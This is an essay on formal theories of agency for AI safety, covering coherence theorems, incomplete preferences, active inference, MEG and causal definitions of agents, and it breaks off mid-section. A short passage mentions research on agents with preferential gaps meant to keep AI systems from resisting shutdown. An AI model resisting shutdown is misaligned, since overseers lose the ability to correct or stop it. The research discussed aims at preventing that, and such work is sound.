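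Arbital's *Coherence theorems* distinguishes theorems about dominated strategies from theorems that match some property of decisions or beliefs with a mathematical structure. Wald's theorem is of the first kind and Savage's is of the second. The coherence theorems fit together well, but they do not all define the same thing. Turing's definition by itself determines the whole class of computable functions, whereas de Finetti's theorem places no constraint on what an agent wants.

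Even Savage's probabilities depend on an extra assumption, that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose someone values staying dry at 1 in any weather and gives rain a probability of 1/2. They would make the same choices if they gave rain a probability of 1/3 and valued staying dry at 1.5 in rain and 0.75 in sunshine, because each probability multiplied by its utility is still 0.5. Savage's assumption excludes the second description. Anyone who wants to infer an AI system's beliefs and goals from its choices needs some assumption of this kind.

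### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first step of the argument about AI because none of the cited theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention dominated strategies, Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs, and Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

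His main target is completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

A money pump can exploit such gaps. The person has the egg and a dollar, and may trade both for the album because they prefer neither side of the trade. They may then trade the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't require either trade. Thornley proposes never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Someone who follows this policy keeps the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires agents to act against their preferences, provided that their strict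 preferences are transitive, they know all the trades in advance, and they can predict their own later choices.

The gap also affects the arguments for the other axioms. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

Some replies to Thornley disputed his terminology. One commenter asked why von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem didn't count as a coherence theorem, since it derives expected utility from intuitive conditions. That is a fair complaint about the title of Thornley's essay, but it doesn't supply the missing theorem about dominated strategies.

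The hospital example suggests a more substantial reply. Suppose the administrator cannot compare children's lives with old people's. One change to his budget would save three more children and lose one old person, and another would save three more old people and lose one child. If he refuses both changes for that reason, he gives up a plan that would save two more of each. With the foresight that Thornley assumes, he can compare whole plans and accept both changes. His choices then fit a consistent exchange rate, such as one child for one old person. By the reasoning behind Wald's theorem, any plan that no other plan or random mixture of plans can beat also fits a consistent exchange rate.

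An agent with preferential gaps can therefore look like an expected utility maximiser in any single problem it has planned for. But nothing determines which exchange rate it will use in the next problem, so it need not have one utility function for all of them. Some researchers want AI systems to have such gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that have preferences between courses of events of the same length but not between short and long ones. The aim is to keep the agents from resisting shutdown. These agents cannot be expected utility maximisers, and their designers treat completeness as optional.

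### The independence axiom

The economist Maurice Allais found choices that violate independence in the 1950s. Yudkowsky uses an adapted version with two pairs of gambles:

- a certain $1 million, or a 90% chance of $5 million
- a 50% chance of $1 million, or a 45% chance of $5 million

Most people choose the certain million from the first pair and the chance of $5 million from the second. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1, and $5 million have utility v. The first choice requires 0.9v to be less than 1. The second requires 0.45v to be more than 0.5, so 0.9v would have to be more than 1.

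To exploit these preferences, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss. The player wins nothing on heads, and on tails plays one gamble from the first pair, set by a switch. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the player is in effect choosing between the second pair of gambles, and so pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player is then choosing between the first pair, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

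Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that the independence axiom follows if agents carry out their plans and judge each later choice only by what is still possible. Edward McClennen accepted the first condition in 1990 but rejected the second. His "resolute" chooser avoids the money pump by moving the switch once and leaving it there. Critics object that such an agent has to choose something it no longer prefers. An agent that isn't resolute and expects to change its mind might pay to have the switch glued in place, even though it could leave the switch alone for free.

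*Independence axiom* (Pruss 2023) derives a version of independence from other conditions, including completeness, transitivity and the principle that improving both parts of a gamble cannot make the gamble worse. People who make the common choices would probably reject this principle. If they were given a certain million after tails instead of the chance of $5 million, and a cent after heads, both parts of the gamble would be better by their own standards, but they would still prefer the original gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which such preferences are rational, so the dispute is about what rationality requires as well as how people behave.

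One can also defend these choices without giving up the axiom. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing when that was likely anyway. If these count as different outcomes, the choices are consistent with the axiom. But with enough such distinctions, any behaviour becomes consistent with it.

### Utility functions over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this into a general objection. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed.

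The first premise is easy to prove. Take any policy that selects one action for each possible history, and assign utility 1 to each action it selects and 0 to every other action. The policy then gets the highest possible total utility. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. MacDermott and colleagues encountered the same problem in their measure of goal-directedness when utilities could depend on the actions themselves.

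Money pumps don't help here. Katja Grace's 2021 essay for AI Impacts, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline, flies away and comes home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The pizza trader might likewise enjoy trading.

The pump works if utility is allowed to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, such as which slice and how many coins the trader ends up with. But the theorems don't justify this restriction, and it excludes some things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

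Yudkowsky replied that training would remove a taste for circular trades, because developers reward AI systems for later outcomes and a system that goes in circles gets less reward. Grace similarly argues that coherence is a force toward goal-directed behaviour. One commenter objected with the example of a pretend stock market in which bored students care only about making prices show funny numbers, and so would leave many chances for easy profit. Another answered that these students would soon run out of money, and traders who wanted to keep theirs would dominate the market.

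These replies give good reasons to expect some AI systems to pursue outcomes, which Shah doesn't deny. But the reasons depend on how people train systems and which systems survive competition, and no coherence theorem includes those facts.

### Active inference

Active inference, the main rival general theory of agency, comes from neuroscience. In this theory, an agent constantly predicts what it will observe. When an observation conflicts with a prediction, the agent can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction that the agent hardly ever revises. For example, someone who firmly predicts being warm puts on a coat when they feel cold.

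Formally, the agent has a preferred probability distribution P* over states of the world. If it can observe those states fully, it chooses the action a with the lowest expected free energy,

G(a) = sum over states s of P(s | a) × ln(P(s | a) / P*(s))

which measures how far the states it expects after the action are from the ones it prefers. If it can observe them only partly, a longer formula also favours actions that provide information.

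*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) claims that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines the evidence for such claims. In one experiment, a reward is in the left or right arm of a maze, the wrong arm carries a penalty of 1 and has no exit, and a cue elsewhere shows which arm is right. Earlier researchers had reported that an expected utility agent is indifferent to the cue. Kuhn calculates that guessing is worth 0 on average and checking the cue first is worth 1, so the agent would check it.

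Kuhn's example is a paraglider who can try to climb a 1 km mountain, with a 60% chance of success, or a 1.5 km mountain, with a 40% chance. Failure means ending up in a chasm at height 0, so the expected height is 0.6 km for both. If P* is proportional to e^height, G is about 0.83 for both, and active inference is indifferent. An expected utility agent may still have a preference. If utility is the square root of height, the expected utilities are 0.60 for the lower mountain and 0.49 for the higher one, so the agent prefers the lower. If utility is the square of height, they are 0.60 and 0.90, so it prefers the higher. But a P* based on the square root of height would also favour the lower mountain, so the example is weaker evidence of a difference between active inference and expected utility than it seems.

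The formula does make active inference disagree with expected utility theory when two outcomes are equally good. Suppose P* gives each of them probability 1/2. An action certain to lead to one of them has G = ln 2, about 0.69, while a coin toss between them has G = 0. An active inference agent therefore prefers the coin toss, but the independence axiom requires an expected utility maximiser to be indifferent.

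Kuhn shows that expected utility theory and active inference can be reconciled by limiting how far deliberation can move an expected utility agent from its initial expectations. With this limit, the agent's choices match those of an active inference agent when states are fully observable and differ slightly when they are not. This result comes closest to an equivalence proof between theories of agency with separate origins, but it requires changing one of the theories first, whereas Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions as the lambda calculus without altering the lambda calculus.

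Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks neither expected utility theory nor active inference is sufficient. He argues that expected utility theory keeps beliefs and goals separate, although agents build both from the same concepts and revise them together. It also fits poorly with agents that learn habits by trial and error before they know why those habits work. Active inference describes beliefs and goals in the same terms, but Ngo doubts it can yet model conflicts between an agent's goals.

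He illustrates the problem of conflict with Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and have to form a single agent. John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible conditions, the combined agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. That agent would give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or not care who gets it. It could not prefer tossing a fair coin for the cake both to giving it all to Alice and to giving it all to Bob. Letting one of them cut and the other choose would be fairer, and each would have a reason to keep to the arrangement.

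Ngo therefore pictures an agent as a coalition whose parts bargain, vote and bet against one another. He conjectures that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at something like a modified form of active inference. If he is right, the two approaches would converge from very different starting points.

### The contrast with 1936

Changing the assumptions makes more difference to theories of rational choice than to computability. De Leeuw and his colleagues showed that adding coin tosses to a Turing machine doesn't let it compute any new functions. Dropping completeness or independence gives theories that permit choices expected utility theory forbids, and people defend those choices as rational.

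The class of computable functions also excludes some well-defined functions, such as the one that solves the halting problem. But any policy can be described as maximizing some utility function over whole histories, so defining agents as utility maximizers excludes no system until someone restricts what can count as an outcome.

The justifications also differ. Turing could describe the steps a clerk takes without mentioning computable functions, but a money-pump argument requires us to attribute goals to the agent first, because we cannot show that it has lost something unless we already know what it wants.

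## Whether the definitions of agency agree with one another

The formal definitions of optimization, goal-directedness and agency differ in the kind of result they produce as well as in what they apply to:

| Definition | What it applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | a single outcome | bits |
| Optimizing system | a physical system | yes or no |
| Agents and devices | a record of inputs and outputs | a probability |
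| MEG | a policy | nats |
| Causal definition | a causal model with mechanisms | yes or no |

These definitions of agency apply to different kinds of objects, so comparing two of them first requires translating the objects of one into the objects of the other. For example, one definition assigns a number of bits to an outcome and another classifies a causal model, and those two results can neither equal nor contradict each other.

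### What an equivalence theorem would state

An equivalence theorem would need a class of systems that both definitions apply to. Small decision problems, such as a mouse choosing between left and right, are a natural choice. Running the mouse's policy many times produces the outcomes needed to calculate optimization power and the records needed for the formula of Orseau and colleagues, and MEG applies to the policy itself. If both definitions give a yes or no, the theorem would state that a system satisfies one exactly when it satisfies the other. If both give numbers, the theorem would only need to state that they rank the systems in the same order.

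The theorem would also have to fix the goal in advance. Agreement for some goal chosen afterwards would mean little, because every policy maximises some utility function over whole histories. The translation would need limits too, because a contrived one could already contain the verdict, as with the contrived codes for Turing machines.

For some pairs of definitions, such a theorem is impossible unless the translation adds information. MEG, for example, depends only on a policy and its environment. Suppose two mice on ice both always go right, where the cheese usually is. If the cheese moved to the left, one mouse would learn to go left and the other would keep going right out of habit. The mice have the same policy now, so they have the same MEG score, but only the adaptable mouse is an agent by the definition of Kenton and colleagues. No formula that uses only the policy and the environment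 can distinguish the two mice.

Optimization power and MEG differ in a similar way. A mouse that tosses a coin and happens to find the cheese has an optimization power of 1 bit, the same as a mouse that follows the smell. But the coin-tossing mouse has a MEG of 0, while the mouse that follows the smell has a MEG of 0.69 nats, because MEG depends on what each mouse would do on other occasions.

### Six test cases

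The table applies the five definitions to six systems. The definitions' authors supplied a few verdicts, such as those on the working thermostat in the columns for devices and causal models. The others come from applying the definitions, which sometimes required choosing a goal or default that another observer might choose differently.

| System | Optimization power | Optimizing system | Agent or device | MEG | Causal definition |
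|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock rolling into a valley | about 0 | yes | device | 0 | no |
| Working thermostat | high | yes, with heater and room | borderline | maximal | only with its designers |
| Thermostat stuck on "heat" | usually low | yes, for a hotter target | device | 0 for the set temperature | no |
| Bottle cap | high | no | device | 0 | only with its designers |
| Lookup table copied from an expert | same as the expert | if it covers disturbances | agent, if large enough | same as the expert | only with whatever produced it |
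| Mouse that always avoids cheese | 0 for getting cheese | yes, for staying away | same as a mouse that seeks cheese | maximal, unless signed | only if it adapts |

The rock, like a ball in a valley, counts as an optimizing system, but it scores about 0 bits because it would have reached the bottom by default. Its MEG score is 0 because it can do only one thing, so its behavior is already certain and assuming it has a goal cannot improve the prediction.

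Suppose the working thermostat takes ten readings, five too cold and five too warm, and always responds correctly. If the set temperature is the only possible goal, the formula of Orseau and colleagues gives these responses a probability of 1/11 if the thermostat is an agent and 1/36 if it is a device that reacts to each reading. The probability that it is an agent is therefore 36/47, or about 0.77. The stuck thermostat responds correctly only five times out of ten. The probability of its responses if it is an agent is 1/2,772, so the probability that it is an agent is about 0.01.

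If the goal is instead to make the room as warm as possible, the stuck thermostat always takes the best action and gets the maximum MEG score of 0.69 nats per decision. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* about a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°, since one can describe it as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. The room with the stuck heater is even an optimizing system in the sense of *The ground of optimization*, because in steady weather it returns to the same high temperature after someone airs it.

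The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. Under many definitions, a system optimizes an objective if the objective is met much better than it would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A bottle cap meets this condition because water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap than without one, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for this purpose. It doesn't meet Yudkowsky's full definition, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that gives the cap a goal. Filan is uneasy about relying on simplicity, since a clumsy optimizer with readable source code might fail the definition for the same reason.

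His other example is harder to dismiss this way. A liver is complicated, and its owner would earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to say that the liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance. One reader suggested that such objects are products of an optimizer, not optimizers themselves, which resembles how the causal definition treats thermostats. Filan answered that the suggested wording would also make natural selection the product of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns.

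Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the criterion also misses real optimizers. The title refers to thought experiments in moral philosophy in which a person acts on her own decision but could not have done otherwise, because someone stood ready to force her. Similarly, if a robot heats a room and a backup would have kept it equally warm, removing the robot does not change the temperature, even though the robot did all the heating.

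The lookup table lists a move for every situation, copied from an expert. Its policy is the same as the expert's, so MEG cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the table is used in ten different situations, once each, with four possible moves, and always makes the single best move toward one of four possible goals. Under Orseau and colleagues' formula, the probability of these moves is 1 in 4¹⁰ (about one in a million) on the device explanation and 1 in 44 on the agent explanation, so the table is almost certainly an agent by that formula.

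Foster would probably deny that a lookup table is an agent. In his account, a robot that follows a predefined trajectory is not an agent, because someone specified its course of action in advance and the robot does not generate it while running. A lookup table responds to what happens, but someone still fixed each response beforehand. Filan also wants a definition based on internal workings, so that one could tell whether a program optimizes by reading its source code, without running it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he knew of no such definition.

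MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying MEG by the sign of the difference between the policy's expected utility and that of random choice, which would give a negative score to the mouse that always avoids cheese. With +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, this mouse averages −1 and a random mouse averages 0, so the cheese-avoiding mouse's score changes from 0.69 to −0.69. They kept the unsigned version for simplicity, and because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. The formula of Orseau and colleagues also scores the two equally in this case. After ten trials with the cheese on each side five times, it gives 0.77 both to a mouse that always gets the cheese and to one that never does, because it allows every error rate up to 100%.

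The definitions do agree at the extremes. A rock on level ground fails all five, and a mouse satisfies all five if it reliably finds the cheese, recovers when someone moves it and adapts to changes in the ice. Most of the disagreements concern systems that get good results but cannot adapt, and systems whose goal differs from the one the observer had in mind.

### A numerical conflict

Optimization power and MEG can rank two policies in opposite orders for the same goal. Suppose three actions lead to outcomes with utilities 2, 1 and 0, all equally likely by default. Yudkowsky's formula gives the best outcome log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, the middle outcome log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits and the worst 0 bits. He scored single outcomes, so averaging the bits over a policy's outcomes extends his measure, and is done only for this comparison.

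A random policy averages (1.585 + 0.585 + 0)/3 = 0.72 bits. A cautious policy that chooses the best action 10% of the time and the middle one 90% averages 0.1 × 1.585 + 0.9 × 0.585 = 0.685 bits, so the random policy has more optimization power.

MEG is 0 for the random policy. For the cautious policy, the calculation is:

1. The model gives the three actions probabilities proportional to e^(2β), e^β and 1.
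2. The cautious policy's average utility is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. The best β gives the model the same average, which happens at β = 0.151.
3. The model then predicts the actions with probabilities 0.385, 0.331 and 0.285.
4. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.1 × ln 0.385 + 0.9 × ln 0.331 = −1.0911.
5. Random prediction gives ln(1/3) = −1.0986, so MEG is 0.0075 nats.

| Policy | Average utility | Optimization power (bits) | MEG (nats) |
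|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Cautious | 1.1 | 0.685 | 0.0075 |

The two measures conflict because optimization power uses only the ranking of outcomes. Moving from the worst outcome to the middle one adds 0.585 bits and moving from the middle to the best adds 1 bit, although both steps add 1 to the utility. The conflict isn't caused by the measures' different zero points. If we subtract the random policy's 0.72 bits from both scores, the cautious policy gets −0.04 and still ranks lower.

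Changing the middle outcome's utility can change MEG a great deal without changing the outcomes' ranking or the optimization power in bits. If that utility is 1.9, the cautious policy's MEG rises to about 0.32 nats. If it is 0.5, the cautious policy's average utility is 0.65, below the random policy's 0.83, so signed MEG ranks the random policy higher, as optimization power does. The two measures conflict when the middle utility is above about 0.82.

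### Counterexamples to MEG

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that measures like MEG confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence.

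MEG gives the opposite result. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is 0 for any utility function the decision cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the least committed policy that achieves it chooses at random. MEG measures how much better that policy predicts behaviour than random prediction does, which here is not at all. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but the scores are equal because none of the behaviours gives any evidence of the goal.

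Rajcic and Søgaard's stone that craves cheese but cannot move also scores 0, as they acknowledge it might. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They doubt that the theorem covers this case, because the mouse's choice does affect its path. The theorem's wording may not cover it, but the reasoning behind the theorem still applies. Both directions have the same utility, so each has a predicted probability of 1/2 for every value of β, and the score is 0.

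A weaker version of the objection still holds. A mouse that methodically checks every corner of an empty grid seems to want cheese, yet its MEG for that goal is 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence in the chosen variables does not show a lack of goal-directedness. One could put the same mouse in a grid with cheese, but that would measure its behaviour in a different situation.

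Granularity is a more serious problem. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want any cheese, that particular piece, or something to eat. If no test separates these goals, they all predict the same behavior and get the same score. MEG can distinguish goals whose predictions differ. In the MEG paper's grid experiments, the best policy for a four-square goal scored 18.9 nats for that goal but 35.4 for the best utility function the search found. But no finite set of tests separates every pair of goals.

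Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each observe the other's move while choosing their own. This creates a loop in the causal graph, and MEG is undefined for graphs with loops. Giving each moment its own variable removes the loop if each mouse sees only the other's previous move. It is still hard to tell whether a mouse that walks away from the cheese is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. One can treat the other mouse as part of the environment, but the score then depends on how that mouse happens to behave.

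They doubt that looking inside a system would help. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Filan's hope for a definition based on a system's internals, because the networks were tiny and a classifier given only raw weights may miss patterns that other methods would find.

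### Partial links between the definitions

The appendix to the MEG paper compares MEG with the causal definition. MacDermott and colleagues describe their mouse in two ways, as an ordinary causal model and as one with separate variables for mechanisms. Both models describe essentially the same situation, and MEG is the same for both, but the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only in the model with mechanism variables. However, MEG can change when the environment does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring it again after experimenters intervene, but leave this extension to future work.

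The mice-on-ice example shows that this would require signed scores. At first both mice go right, which is the better choice, and score 0.69. When the cheese moves to the left, the adaptable mouse goes left and scores 0.69 again. The other mouse keeps going right, which is now the worse choice. It scores −0.69 if scores are signed, but the same 0.69 as the adaptable mouse if they are not.

For perfect agents facing a single decision, the two definitions are equivalent in a limited sense. Signed MEG reaches its maximum only if the system always takes the best action and no other action is equally good. A system with the maximum score in every altered environment must therefore change its decision rule whenever the best action changes, which is what the causal test tests for. Conversely, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents maximise expected utility after every change, and such an agent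 gets the maximum score wherever one action is best. The argument does not cover a mouse that adapts to each change but then makes the right choice only 80% of the time, because the mouse would score 0.19 each time and Kenton and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) brings the two approaches closer. It keeps the causal definition's mechanism variables but, like MEG, treats utility as a function of other variables rather than as a separate variable. A "rationality relation" specifies which policies an agent with a given utility function could adopt in each context. One such relation requires a best response, and looser ones could allow for mistakes. The paper describes this as a starting point for a formal account, not a full account of agency.

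Levine translates between expected utility and active inference. If g(x) is the probability that an active inference agent's goal assigns to an observation x, one can set the utility of x to ln g(x). The agent's expected free energy is then the negative of the sum of its expected utility and the information it expects to gain about the state of the world. Without the information term, the agent would choose the same policies as an expected utility maximizer, but the term can change its choice. For example, an active inference agent prefers a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to getting either one for certain, because seeing the result provides ln 2 nats of information.

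### General agents and world models

The strongest theorem connecting competence at pursuing goals with something else is about knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the policy of a sufficiently general agent determines how its environment works. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other.
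- The agent sees the state fully, has at least two actions and does not choose at random.
- It can pursue any goal consisting of up to n steps in sequence, or of alternatives made from such sequences.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, an observer can estimate p from the agent's choices with an error of at most

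√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a mouse on ice moves the way it intends with probability 0.75. For n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.07. Multiplying n − 1 by 100 reduces the bound to 0.007.

The proof gives the agent goals with two alternatives, and the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing. For example, one alternative could be to succeed in at most k of 20 attempts to move right, and the other to succeed in more than k. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, "more than k" is likelier up to k = 14 and "at most k" is likelier from k = 15. An agent that always picks the likelier alternative therefore switches at k = 15, which gives the estimate 15/20 = 0.75.

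General competence is essential, but perfection matters less. Richens and colleagues also proved that even a perfect agent that considers only the next step need not reveal anything definite about these probabilities, because it only has to identify which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

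*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the conditions. It allows agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The method needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

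The result also allows agents that cannot fully see the state, even if all states look the same to them. This is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, and an agent with unlimited time can reach them by wandering at random. It only has to know beforehand which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

These theorems come with a translation in each direction, somewhat like those between Turing machines and recursive functions. An algorithm extracts a world model from the policy, and planning with an accurate world model produces a good policy for any of the goals. But the translations preserve information about the environment and do not preserve agency. A program that only predicts the weather may contain an excellent model and have no goals, and a vast lookup table that passed every test would contain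 a world model, as a planner would. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show how an agent uses its model, or whether it plans.

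## Why no agreed definition has emerged

Nobody has proved any two of the main definitions of agency equivalent, except in narrow special cases, and some systems count as agents under one definition but not another. There are five common explanations for this lack of agreement, and more than one could be true. Each leads us to expect different things about the definitions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
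|---|---|
| It is too early | Definitions grow closer as people work on them |
| The word covers several concepts | Definitions made for one purpose agree, and those made for different purposes go on disagreeing |
| Agency is relative to a frame | Definitions agree once everyone makes the same choices about boundary, variables and goal |
| Agency comes in degrees | Definitions agree about large differences between systems and disagree about small ones |
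| No problem has forced a definition | People manage with rough definitions until a proof needs an exact one |

### Too little time

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that looks for a mathematical theory of agents, and some of its researchers take computability as their model. *My research agenda in agent foundations* expresses hope for a formulation of "agent" that would do for AI what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies and the Church-Turing thesis did for computing. Such a formulation may require ideas nobody has had yet. The essay *Agent foundations* suggests that Archimedes could have worked out almost none of computability theory.

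How long people have been trying depends on where one starts to count:

| Computability, up to 1936 | Years | Agency, up to 2026 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900: Hilbert's tenth problem | 36 | 1973: "agent" appears in an AI paper | 53 |
| 1917: Hilbert calls for the study of decidability | 19 | 1995: researchers complain that "agent" has no agreed definition | 31 |
| 1928: Hilbert and Ackermann's Entscheidungsproblem | 8 | 2008: Yudkowsky's optimization power | 18 |
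| 1934: two exact definitions exist | 2 | 2018: Orseau and colleagues add a formula for agents and devices | 8 |

Counting from 1973 is unfair, since that paper used the word only in passing, to describe a kind of program component. But even counting from the later starting points, agency has gone longer without an agreed definition than computability did.

Few people have worked full-time on defining agency. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety. It lists three active agent foundations groups with eight members in total, and another ten people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an entry marked as closed in 2024. These figures are guesses based on team pages and LinkedIn profiles, and they leave out a lot of relevant work. For example, the paper by Abel and colleagues on agency and frames has sixteen authors,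 fifteen of them at Google DeepMind. In any case, defining computability didn't take many people either. Gödel, Herbrand, Church, Kleene, Rosser, Turing and Post did most of the work.

A better explanation is that hard problems usually take much longer than eight years to solve. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collects conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimates that half remain open after 117 years. At that rate, a problem has a 5% chance of being solved within 8 years, 10% within 18 and 27% within 53. The estimate is rough, partly because unusually hard conjectures are more likely to become famous. Still, it suggests that the convergence on a definition of computability in the 1930s was exceptionally fast and that the lack of an agreed definition of agency is unremarkable.

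That curve predates AI systems that prove theorems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's model Astra, then unreleased, had made ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. We could expect a difficult proof about agency soon if the problem were stated as exactly as Erdős's were. But before anyone can try to prove that two definitions of agency are equivalent, someone has to choose the definitions and a way of translating between them.

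Before 1934 logicians lacked definitions of computability, and once they had two, they proved them equivalent in about two years. AI researchers, by contrast, already have several definitions of agency, and these conflict. The right definition may not be among them yet, just as the primitive recursive functions were a false start for computability. But anyone who argues this no longer expects the existing definitions to grow closer. Those definitions have moved a little closer already. For example, the 2026 paper *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* combines features of MEG and the causal definition.

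Expert pessimism isn't much evidence about whether a question can be settled. Von Neumann called the Entscheidungsproblem "far too difficult" in 1931, five years before Church and Turing settled it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's incompleteness theorem of the same year already implied the answer, but nobody noticed for more than three decades. Claims that we are confused about agency deserve similar caution. In February 2026 Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, wrote in *We are confused about agency* that this phrase is a common membership signal in one AI safety research culture, where people usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development. He isn't sure whether it is true.

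### One word for several concepts

Complaints about the word "agent" have hardly changed in thirty years. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes a 1995 warning by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that the word might become a "noise term". A 1999 textbook found general agreement only that autonomy was central. Some researchers then also required agents to be mobile, and others required them never to communicate anything they knew to be false. More recently, two papers at the same AI conference used the word for language models that make medical decisions together and for systems trained to play games like hide and seek.

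Companies' definitions also differ. *Defining AI Agents* quotes one from OpenAI that emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, and one from Anthropic that emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and tools. For philosophers, agency raises questions about intentions and about how mental states cause actions, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out, but a software engineer can build an agent without answering them.

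This variety could still reflect a single notion. Logicians of the 1920s wrote about finite, constructive and mechanical procedures without settling whether these were the same, and much of what they had in mind turned out to fit one class of functions. The same could happen with agency, depending on whether its meanings still differ once people try to make them exact.

Foster tried to make agency precise enough for computer science, and stopped short of a formal model on purpose. An agent in his proposal has four parts, written (G, Π, M, E):

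- G is a specification of its goal, which may be incomplete or change.
- Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system is running.
- M is a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next.
- E is an interface to the environment, made up of the available actions and observations.

Foster leaves open what kind of function Π is, how to represent the agent's history and when a goal counts as achieved. Turing's definition would have had a similar gap if he had said that a machine has a tape, a state and some rule for continuing, without requiring the rule to be a finite table. Nobody could prove such a definition equivalent to another, because the proof would need the missing details. Foster wanted to show which problems agents create for existing software, and four loosely described parts are enough for that.

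*A Matter of Time* (2026) also aims at a general theory, but starts from living things. It defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining system to preserve the conditions it needs to survive, and distinguishes this from a machine's pursuit of a goal its designer assigned. It holds that agency also requires adjusting to events that have not happened yet. A program that plans and carries out a week of work for its user would be an agent under Foster's definition, but on this account it wouldn't even be goal-directed. A bacterium looking for food would be goal-directed, but its set of responses is fixed, so it has no policy generator in Foster's sense.

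Each of these two accounts therefore counts as agents some things that the other excludes. When logicians found that the primitive recursive functions did not include every computable function, they could keep them all and add more. But widening either definition of agency to include the other's cases would remove the distinction it was meant to draw. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports a different problem with very broad definitions, which may count thermostats or even soap bubbles as agents. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that deliberate with a model of the world, but does not claim that this is the only correct notion and allows that other fields may need different ones.

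The evidence for several concepts is good where the definitions come from biology, philosophy and engineering. It is weaker within AI safety, where MEG and the causal definition had partly the same authors and similar purposes. These two definitions still disagree about two mice that behave alike today if only one would adapt to a change. They seem to describe different concepts: how well a goal predicts behaviour, and whether the behaviour would still follow the goal if circumstances changed. But if we count every disagreement as the discovery of another concept, no evidence could count against the explanation that there are several.

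### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues begin with four conditions for agency, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors. They argue that we can't tell whether a system meets any of the four without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. A thermostat can illustrate each one:

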